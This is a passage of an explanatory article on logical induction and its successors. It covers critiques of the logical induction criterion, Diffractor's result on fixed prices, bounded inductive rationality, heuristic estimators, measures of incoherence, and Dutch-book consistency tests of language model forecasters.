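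The comparison with Solomonoff therefore holds fairly well for the number of settled mistakes, but not for the time between them. Solomonoff's predictor sees the right answer after every prediction, whereas a trader in LIA may wait an extremely long time for a proof. The forecasting researcher was less interested in formal logic than in predicting observations, where bets settle promptly. The critic thought the lack of a general deadline mattered even more in forecasting. Prompt results remove the wait for proofs, but they don't move a useful trader up LIA's list of traders.

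Weighting by length also has problems. LIA adds one new trader a day, so the 50-bit program in this example would not start trading until about day 10¹⁵. A modified version could include all programs of up to n bits by day n, but on day 50 it would have to run around 10¹⁵ traders. Program length also depends on the programming language. Solomonoff's predictions depend only weakly on that choice, but the forecasting researcher did not know whether the same was true of logical inductors. Translating a program into another language can change its running time as well as its length, which makes the question harder when traders have time limits.

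### A shorter list with the same prices

To separate LIA's visible behaviour from its guarantee, the critic proposed considering a version that stops adding traders after some unimaginably large number N. Trader k starts on day k, so every price up to day N would be the same and no one would ever see a difference. Yet this version would no longer have the guarantee against all efficiently computable traders. The critic concluded that the guarantee could not be what made the prices useful to anyone.

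The forecasting researcher replied that the first N traders would still be unable to exploit the shortened algorithm. Proving that the prices of one sequence of theorems come within a given margin of $1 requires only one trader, so the result still holds if that trader is among the first N. The critic answered that the original theorems cover infinitely many sequences, so the shortened algorithm would lose the guarantee for almost all of them, and someone would have to work out which ones it still covered.

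Both points are correct. Someone who cares about particular patterns needs to know where the traders that detect them are on the list and how much weight those traders have. A description of LIA with a definite list includes both facts, but the criterion includes neither. So the thought experiment is an argument against using the criterion as a measure of quality, but not against the method of combining traders.

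### How much a general deadline could promise

The critic mainly objected that the guarantees are pointwise, meaning they hold for each pattern separately. Suppose a reasoner learns pattern number k on day 10^k. It eventually learns every pattern, and for any finite collection there is a day by which it has learned them all. But on every day, infinitely many patterns remain unlearned. A uniform guarantee would give a single day by which the reasoner had learned every pattern.

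A participant who defended the criterion argued that this would be too much to require of any reasoner. Suppose the requirement were a day after which no trader could multiply its money by more than a small factor. A trader's program can contain facts that are hard to compute, such as a block of 1,000 digits of π too remote for the reasoner to calculate by that day. With no reason to favour any of the 10^1000 possible blocks, the reasoner prices each at 10^(−1000) dollars. A trader whose program happens to contain the right block can buy shares in it at that price and receive $1 for each. A reasoner could prevent this only by already knowing all such facts.

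The forecasting researcher made a similar point about ordinary learning. If two hypotheses make the same predictions until a very late date, no person or method can tell them apart before then. This part of the criticism applies to any theory of logical uncertainty, and to theories of prediction in general.

The participant also argued that a pointwise guarantee is more useful than it sounds because a single trader can do many jobs. One polynomial-time program can check a growing set of sentences for incoherence, search for proofs in several ways and track many statistical patterns. The market eventually withstands this program, so it gets all of these approximately right at once. On this view, the further guarantee one can reasonably ask for is a simple limit on how much each trader can multiply its money, which LIA provides through the traders' initial wealth.

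The critic still objected that efficiently computable traders and exploitation were new concepts Garrabrant and colleagues had chosen, and that they might be the wrong ones if they made useful uniform results impossible. But the example of the stored digits shows only that one very strong guarantee is impossible. It does not rule out a weaker guarantee that varies with the length of a trader's program, and the calculation for the 50-bit program suggests what such a guarantee might look like when bets settle quickly.

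The two sides agreed on more by the end than at the start. The critic allowed that a faster version of LIA with a well-chosen list might perform well, but expected the criterion to have little to do with its success. The critic thought the criterion might serve at most as a sanity check, and was unsure even of that, because a fast method might need to make some of the errors the criterion forbids. The forecasting researcher agreed that the criterion was weak by itself, but said that proving anything satisfied it had been difficult and that the construction probably had stronger properties nobody had yet formulated.

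The participant who had defended pointwise guarantees conceded that practical algorithms were unlikely to look much like LIA, because finding fixed points is so hard. The participant also agreed with the critic that the comparison with ensemble methods, which combine several predictors, was confusing. LIA's traders are better understood as a class of possible models, so the practical success of ensemble methods is not much evidence that LIA's approach will work.

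### Why the final prices fail the test

The essay's author thought the criterion was too weak. A result by a researcher who writes as Diffractor suggests that it is also too strong. A logical inductor's price for each sentence converges to a limit. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows that a trader could exploit a reasoner that posted these limiting prices every day, or any other prices that never change.

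If the fixed prices are incoherent, a trader can repeat the same profitable bets forever. Suppose instead that they are coherent, and take an endless series of yes-or-no questions for which every combination of answers is consistent with the theory. The first m questions have 2^m possible sets of answers. Exactly one set is right, so the prices of the sentences stating each set add up to $1, and the cheapest sentence costs at most 2^(−m) dollars.

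The trader works through all these sentences, for every m in turn. Each day it sells whatever it holds and spends $1 on the next sentence. Since prices never change, it always gets its dollar back, and it can never lose more than $1. When it reaches the cheapest sentence about the first ten questions, it can buy at least 1,024 shares, so it is at least $1,023 ahead in a world where that sentence is true. With 20 questions, it is more than $1 million ahead. Its possible gains have no limit, so it exploits the market.

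The post's example of such questions used statements about the consistency of Peano arithmetic and of stronger theories. A commenter pointed out that these statements are not independent, because if a stronger theory is consistent, so is any weaker theory it contains. Some combinations of answers are therefore impossible. The commenter corrected the example by using self-referential sentences instead, and the result still holds.

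This trader can't exploit a real logical inductor, because the inductor's prices keep moving. The trader must either lose money repeatedly when it sells or fail to find ever-cheaper shares that pay off in a plausible world. Diffractor takes this as a sign that the criterion restricts how prices approach their limit rather than what the limit is.

The final prices are not a market in the formal sense, because a market must be computable and no program can compute coherent probabilities for Peano arithmetic. But they would fail the logical induction criterion even if computability were not required. This is odd for a standard of rational belief, since a logical inductor's prices converge to these probabilities.

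The post divides the criterion into two conditions. The first rules out prices that let a trader gain in every plausible world. The second, which the post calls Occamian, rules out prices so low that a trader could gain without limit in some plausible world. The final prices meet the first condition but not the second. The trader's gains are unlimited only in worlds that no program can describe. If a program could list the right answers to the questions in a world, the final price of every initial run of those answers would stay above some fixed positive amount, which would limit the trader's gains in that world.

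Diffractor considers two ways to relax the definition of exploitation. The first would count gains only if the worlds in which they occur have a positive total probability. The second would require the trader's net worth to rise towards infinity and stay high. The trader in the proof would not meet this second requirement, because it is $1 down on most days, even in its best world.

The commenter doubted that the requirement to stay high would protect the final prices, and sketched a trader that would defeat it. This trader buys longer and longer conjunctions ("A", "A and B", "A and B and C"), choosing each new sentence so that a share of the nth conjunction costs at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. It spends 2⁻ⁿ dollars on the nth conjunction, which buys at least one share, and never spends more than $1 in total. If all the sentences are true, its net worth grows by at least about a dollar with each purchase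 and never falls back.

Later work, mostly by Sam Eisenstat, reportedly found that relaxing the criterion would make less difference than one might expect. Fixed prices can satisfy the relaxed criterion for one particular deductive process, but a method that satisfies it for every deductive process also satisfies the original one. Intuitively, fixed prices that suit Peano arithmetic amount to knowing the subject in advance, while a method that has to work for any theory must learn from the proofs it sees. The finding is tentative because the researcher who described it was recalling it from memory, thought it might need extra technical assumptions, and later said that nobody had written it up.

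Diffractor's result concerns the criterion and does not change how LIA behaves. It also has no bearing on delay, because no reasoner could post the final prices on any finite day. It does count against treating the criterion as a complete definition of rational belief about logic, but Garrabrant and colleagues claim only that the criterion captures "a portion" of good reasoning.

Researchers still disagree about how serious this result is. The researcher who described Eisenstat's work found it puzzling but far from damning, because logical inductors do come to trust their future opinions more than their present ones. In August 2026, another forum writer gave the result as the reason for abandoning logical induction altogether, but wondered whether it was wise to give up whole lines of research over a single deep problem.

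## Later theories and tests for reasoners with finite resources

The logical induction criterion does not show how much computation a reasoner needs before its probabilities become useful. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out this gap and the lack of any upper bound on what a limited reasoner can achieve. Some later researchers changed the task, so that the reasoner has to make good choices or draw estimates from particular arguments. Others dropped the endless sequence of days and measured how incoherent a finite set of probabilities is at a single moment.

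### Agents that hold hypotheses to their promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies the idea of competing programs to decisions. In each round, an agent picks from a finite list of options and states an estimate of the reward it will get, then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory does not define what reward the other options would have given.

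Hypotheses take over the role of traders. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for it. The agent rejects the hypothesis in that round if the promise is higher than the agent's own estimate. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

1. It does not overestimate in the long run. For every margin ε, the average of (estimate − reward) over the first T rounds is at most ε once T is large enough.
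2. It has evidence against any hypothesis that it rejects infinitely often. It must have tested the hypothesis by following its recommendation in some set of rounds, and the total of (reward − promise) over those tests must fall towards minus infinity as the rejections continue.

Suppose that in round t the agent chooses between a sure reward of xₜ and a reward equal to the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the sure reward and promises exactly xₜ. The reward always matches the promise, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, and its estimate must eventually be at least xₜ in every round. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, its tests of this hypothesis earn 0.5 on average, which is 0.01 more than promised, so the agent must eventually stop rejecting it too. The same holds for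 promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.

The agent's estimate is therefore eventually at least the larger of xₜ and 1/2, up to an error that shrinks to zero. The first condition requires the agent to earn that much on average, which it can do only by choosing the digit when xₜ is below 1/2 and the sure amount when xₜ is above 1/2, except in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero.

The promises matter because an agent that compared only the average rewards of different policies could misjudge which is better. Suppose it tests "take the largest number on offer" when the options are 0.2 and 0.4, and tests "take the smallest number above a half" when the options are 0.6 and 0.9. The first policy earns 0.4 and the second earns 0.6, so the worse policy looks better. But a hypothesis that recommends the largest number can promise 0.9 in the second case, and the agent can't keep rejecting it because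 following its recommendation always earns the promised reward.

The result on lotteries generalises the π example. It concerns an option whose rewards have expected values that a fast program can compute. The rewards count as pseudorandom if no rule that runs within a given time limit can pick out an infinite set of rounds in which they differ on average from those values. An agent that runs within the same time limit then earns at least the expected values on average. The rewards must be pseudorandom for the agent, not just for the hypotheses, because the agent decides when to test the hypotheses.

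The theory thus penalises broken promises instead of incoherent prices. The agent announces only one estimate per round, for the option it takes, so nobody can compare its estimates for two related sentences. But Oesterheld and colleagues show that if an agent could efficiently identify an option with a guaranteed payoff, it earns at least that payoff on average, which protects it from repeated Dutch books in the limit. They leave open whether a modified criterion could also imply coherence properties like those of logical inductors.

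### What the agent can guarantee after finitely many rounds

The two conditions, like the logical induction criterion, place no requirement on any particular round. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory can tell a reasoner, for every problem, how best to spend, say, ten hours of computing time. But the agent they construct has properties that hold after finitely many rounds.

The agent runs an auction among hypotheses. Each hypothesis has an account that starts at zero and receives a small allowance every round, which in one version is 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis number i in round n. A hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the actual reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money.

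No account that has held money can fall below zero, so the agent's total overestimation never exceeds the total allowance. After 1,000 rounds the allowance totals about 12.3, so the agent has overestimated its rewards by at most about 0.012 per round on average. After a million rounds, that average is at most about 0.00002.

If a hypothesis always keeps its promises, its account never shrinks, because the reward covers the bid whenever it wins. The agent can therefore no longer reject it once its allowances add up to the amount it promises. If the promise is 0.5, this takes about 150,000 rounds for hypothesis number 5 and about 3 × 10²¹ rounds for number 10.

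The designer can shorten these waits with a larger allowance. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) also meets the paper's requirements, and it cuts the wait to 49 rounds for hypothesis 5 and about 660 for hypothesis 10. But it raises the limit on average overestimation over the first 1,000 rounds from 0.012 to 0.10.

A program can compute these deadlines because a reward arrives in every round, whereas it can't compute the deadlines for the prices of theorems. But the deadlines still depend on an arbitrary list, which was also a complaint about LIA, and they apply only to hypotheses whose promised rewards arrive.

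The agent also needs much less computing time than LIA, relative to the programs it evaluates. If each hypothesis may use time proportional to some function g(t), the agent needs g(t) multiplied by a factor that grows without limit, as slowly as the designer likes. A slower-growing factor saves time by adding new hypotheses later. Except in trivial cases, the agent needs this extra factor. Without it, a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would reject the hypothesis forever without testing it.

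### Two agents playing a game

When two such agents play a game against each other, each one's reward depends on a program that is also learning. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for this case, which is game theorists' term for a result showing that a wide range of outcomes is possible. In the long run, each agent earns on average at least its maximin value, the highest reward it can guarantee with a fixed choice, whatever the other does. Conversely, for any pattern of play that gives both players more than their maximin values, some pair of these agents converges to a pattern arbitrarily close to it.

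The Prisoner's Dilemma is an example. Suppose both players get 0.7 if they cooperate and 0.3 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Defecting guarantees at least 0.3, so mutual cooperation is one of the patterns the theorem covers. If the players both cooperate in 90% of rounds and estimate their average reward at 0.5, their estimate is too low, because those rounds alone contribute 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 to the average.

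A hypothesis may recommend defecting and promise a reward of 0.9. Defecting would earn 1 in 90% of rounds, but the agent tests the hypothesis only in some of the other 10%, when the other player also defects. Each test earns 0.3, which is 0.6 less than promised, so the agent has enough evidence to keep rejecting the hypothesis.

Oesterheld and colleagues find the theorem attractive because it allows agents that care only about the current round to cooperate in a game where many learning methods end in mutual defection. But the theorem shows only that the criterion permits cooperation. The criterion also permits much worse patterns, and the agents' cooperation depends on a testing schedule that someone has arranged for them.

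### Self-prediction and the order of traders

Oesterheld and colleagues considered an agent that uses a logical inductor's probabilities to maximise its expected reward. Such an agent's beliefs about actions it never takes could stay wrong. More recently, a researcher working on a theory of agency proposed keeping the logical inductor and examining what the inductor's self-knowledge could explain.

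A logical inductor learns what its own current probabilities are, with an error that shrinks to zero, and it learns to anticipate its later ones. If its predictions also control something in the world, such as a robot arm, it should learn that certain events happen whenever it expects them to. The proposal treats such self-fulfilling beliefs as the inductor's actions, and goals as likely outcomes that depend on those actions. Game theory normally takes the players' choices and payoffs as given, while this approach would try to derive them from the players' beliefs.

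The proposal's author acknowledges that some self-fulfilling beliefs are not intuitively actions. Another difficulty is that if choosing amounts to being uncertain about what one will do, a logical inductor would gradually lose its capacity for choice as it became more rational, because its beliefs converge.

The same researcher interprets the order of LIA's traders as an inductive bias, a tendency to consider some ideas before others. On this view, the agent in Garrabrant's example that keeps picking 5 has a strong preference for 5. This fits the agent's behaviour, but any persistent mistake could be explained as a preference in the same way, so the theory would need an independent way to tell mistakes from preferences.

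The researcher also objects that a logical inductor must learn the nth digit of a number like π by day n, although the digits follow no visible pattern, and suggests protecting the market only against traders that are simple by some measure. But the inductor has to learn these digits because a trader has time to calculate them, and a short program is enough to do it. Limiting the length of traders' programs would therefore not remove the requirement, while limiting their running time more tightly might.

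### Estimates based on arguments

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start instead from how mathematicians estimate things they can't prove. The usual method is to presume that two quantities are independent until someone gives an argument that they are connected. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), mentions that in 1971 Erdős and Ulam used a heuristic argument to support Fermat's last theorem, which nobody had yet proved. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2.

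A simple argument of this kind estimates how many sums of two fifth powers are themselves fifth powers. There are about a million pairs of whole numbers a and b between 1,000 and 2,000. For each pair, a⁵ + b⁵ is at least 2 × 10¹⁵, and neighbouring fifth powers that large are more than 8 × 10¹² apart. If the sums land on fifth powers no more often than chance would suggest, the expected number of solutions among all the pairs is less than one in 8 million. The estimate is defeasible, meaning that a further argument could overturn it, for example by showing a reason why such sums tend to be fifth powers.

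Christiano and colleagues call a procedure that turns arguments like this into estimates a heuristic estimator. They propose coherence conditions for it, and the thesis studies two such conditions for logical circuits: the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and the estimator should respect proofs. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Logical inductors acquire a related property in the limit, because traders exploit any errors they can predict. For heuristic estimators, it would be a requirement on the estimates themselves.

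A heuristic estimator would suit a reasoner that has a few arguments and needs an estimate immediately, because it would not have to wait for a market to learn from thousands of similar cases. But Christiano and colleagues left open their main problem, which was whether any estimator can accept the seemingly valid uses of the presumption of independence without also accepting spurious ones. The standard that a heuristic estimator should meet was therefore still unsettled when they proposed the approach, whereas logical induction has an algorithm that provably meets its standard.

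### Measuring incoherence by guaranteed loss

A reasoner that can't be coherent might want to know how incoherent it is. According to *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* (2015), the usual theory separates people who obey the laws of probability perfectly from those who don't, which makes it hard to see how the laws could guide human beings.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, use the Dutch book to measure how incoherent a person's probabilities are. Doubling every stake doubles the guaranteed loss, so they divide that loss by a measure of how much is at stake and take the highest ratio that any set of bets can achieve.

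For example, the person who pays 60 cents each for tickets on "even" and "odd" is certain to lose 20 cents. Each ticket has a stake of $1, so the rate of incoherence is 0.1 if you divide the loss by the total stakes and 0.2 if you divide it by the larger stake. Schervish and colleagues discuss several such choices without settling on one.

The choice can change the best way to bet. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, consider someone who will pay 60, 70 and 20 cents for tickets on three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. A gambler who sells all three tickets collects $1.50, pays out $1 on the winning one and gains 50 cents. The gambler could lose 40, 30 and 80 cents on the three bets taken separately, so the gain is a third of the $1.50 at risk. If the gambler sells only the first two tickets, the sure gain falls to 30 cents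 but the amount at risk falls to 70 cents, so the rate of gain rises to three sevenths.

Seidenfeld and colleagues apply the idea to mathematics. They begin with the statistician Leonard Savage's 1967 complaint that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to calculate it to comply fully with the theory of probability, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. In response, they accept that uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent and look for methods that reduce the incoherence.

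Seidenfeld and colleagues use the example of 2/π, the share of a circle's area that an inscribed square covers. Suppose someone starts with a spread of probabilities over possible values of 2/π, draws random points in the circle, and uses Bayes' rule to update on how many land in the square. The initial probabilities are incoherent, because 2/π is a constant. But Seidenfeld and colleagues show that the updated probabilities almost surely concentrate on the true value, and that the rate of incoherence falls to zero. They conclude that "betting like a coherent Bayesian makes sense even if you are incoherent".

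The method's typical error after n points is about 0.48/√n, which is roughly 0.0005 after a million points and 5 billionths after 10¹⁶. But the example relies on someone having already turned the question into one about random samples, and nobody knows how to do that for most open problems in mathematics. Applying the measure to a single constant also requires knowing the answer, because the incoherence of an estimate is then its distance from the true value. The measure is easier to use when the prices concern several events whose logical relations are known.

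### Consistency checks for language models

Researchers have applied guaranteed-loss measures to the forecasts of language models, AI programs that learn from large amounts of text. Consistency is an attractive test because researchers can check it without waiting to learn the outcomes. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models logically related questions separately and compared the answers.

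One measure of an inconsistency's size is the largest profit a trader can guarantee against a market maker whose prices move as the trader buys and sells. If the prices were fixed, a trader could make unlimited money from any inconsistency. A trader who moves the price of a sentence from p to q earns ln(q/p) if the sentence is true and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it is false.

For example, suppose a model assigns 70% to a question and 40% to a paraphrase of it. The trader does best by moving both prices to 55.5%. If the answer is yes, the trader loses 0.232 on the first question and gains 0.327 on the second. If the answer is no, the trader gains 0.394 on the first and loses 0.299 on the second, so the profit is about 0.095 either way. Assigning 50% to a question and 60% to its negation allows a profit of about 0.01, and Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure.

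They tested versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1, o1-mini and o1-preview, some with instructions to reason before answering. The questions included 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 the researchers generated from news articles. Most models faced 5,000 sets of related questions, 500 for each of ten checks. The table gives the correlation between a model's inconsistency on each check and its Brier score, the average squared difference between its forecasts and what happened. A positive number means that less consistent models tended to be less accurate.

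| Check | What the probabilities must satisfy | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and "not P" add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Equivalent questions get equal probabilities | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, P is no more likely than Q | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
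| And | "P and Q" is no more likely than either, and at least P + Q − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | "P or Q" is at least as likely as either, and at most P + Q | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same rule for a chain of three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P equals its average over Q and "not Q", weighted by their probabilities | 0.20 | −0.11 |

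Across all ten checks, the correlation with Brier scores was 0.62 for the site questions and 0.49 for the news questions. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same scores. Much of the link may therefore exist because better models do better at most things. The checks on conditional probability were more informative than the exam, but a high correlation among a small group of models doesn't show that making a model more consistent would make it more accurate.

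Paleka and colleagues tested this with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. Given a question, the program generates related ones, finds the trader's best prices for the whole set, and answers with the corrected price. It made GPT-4o mini more consistent on the checks it used, but did not reliably improve the model's consistency on other checks or the accuracy of its forecasts.

Part of the reason is mathematical. Moving a model's incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones guarantees a lower total squared error over the whole set of sentences, but not a lower error on the question someone wanted answered. Suppose a model gives 60% to both P and "not P", and someone corrects both to 50%. The total squared error falls from 0.52 to 0.50, whichever sentence is true. But if P is true, the squared error for P rises from 0.16 to 0.25, while the error for "not P" falls from 0.36 to 0.25.

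Paleka and colleagues base their measure on Dutch book arguments and the theory of market makers, and do not cite logical induction. Meeting one standard does not guarantee meeting the other. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the checks for negation, paraphrase and expected evidence, yet a trader could make unlimited money from it by buying shares in theorems. Conversely, a logical inductor may fail all ten checks on any given day.

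### Searching for every Dutch book in a small set

A list of checks can miss incoherence that involves more sentences than any single check covers. Suppose A, B and C each cost 50 cents, and "exactly one of A and B", "exactly one of B and C" and "exactly one of A and C" each cost $1. The prices for each pair are coherent by themselves, because the two sentences in a pair could always have opposite truth values. But at most two of the three $1 sentences can be true, so someone who sells all three collects $3 and pays out at most $2.

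In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) avoid this problem by searching for the most profitable Dutch book among all the events in a fixed set. They credit the idea to de Finetti's theorem. Their measure is the highest guaranteed profit per dollar of total stakes, which also equals the smallest margin by which the probabilities need to move to become coherent. For the person who gives 60% to both "even" and "odd", the measure is 0.1, because moving each probability to 50% makes them coherent.

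In one test, 15 language models received the past 60 days of returns for a stock and were asked about the next day's return. The return could fall into any of four ranges, which gives 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible, such as "in one of the two middle ranges". In one case, a model gave 40% and 38.33% to the two middle ranges but 81.67% to their union. If these probabilities are treated as prices for bets that pay $1, a trader can sell the bet on the union, buy the bets on the two ranges and keep the difference of 3.34 cents. The stakes on the three bets add up to $3, so the profit is about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

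Across 100 stock-date pairs, the average profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Adding irrelevant details to a question could increase incoherence tenfold. Linking several stocks or days in a question also increased it.

The search is feasible because the events distinguish few possible outcomes. One day has four, and each further day multiplies the number by four, so four days have 256 and ten would have more than a million. Andrews and Sarkar can therefore rule out every Dutch book within a small set of events, but checking coherence remains difficult in general.

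### Training models against limited traders

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) describes itself as applying logical induction's idea of limited traders on a finite scale. It limits traders by the number of sentences they can combine instead of by their running time. A trader of size 2 can bet on a sentence and its negation, or on two wordings of the same question. A trader of size 3 can bet on the premises and conclusion of a simple inference. For any fixed size, a program can check all the permitted bets in polynomial time, but checking full coherence is NP-complete. Traders of size 4 may still be able to exploit prices that traders of size 3 cannot.

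The trader that compares wordings reveals a problem with how language models learn. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of texts by two authors, one who always asserts a sentence and one who always denies it. Of the first author's texts, 60% are formal, compared with 40% of the second's. A model that predicts these texts as well as possible assigns the sentence a probability of 60% in a formal context and 40% in an informal one. Both probabilities correctly reflect which author is likely to be writing. But if the model traded at these probabilities, a user who could ask in either style could buy a $1 bet on the sentence for 40 cents, sell it for 60 and make 20 cents whether or not the sentence is true. More text of the same kind would not close the gap, because training to predict text does not involve comparing the two answers.

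Dragonevskiy therefore trained small models to reduce the profit of such traders. This cut the profit from bets on negations about a hundredfold, but half the runs collapsed into uninformative answers. Adding a term that rewarded calibration prevented the collapse without reducing accuracy on the task. The models also improved on a wording of negation not seen in training, though less than on familiar wordings.

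In a larger model with 7 billion parameters, the traders found almost no incoherence, but the model was also almost certain of most of its answers. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Traders who can profit only from contradictions between answers cannot profit from such a forecaster. A logical inductor's traders can also profit from confident errors about provable sentences, even when the prices are consistent with one another.
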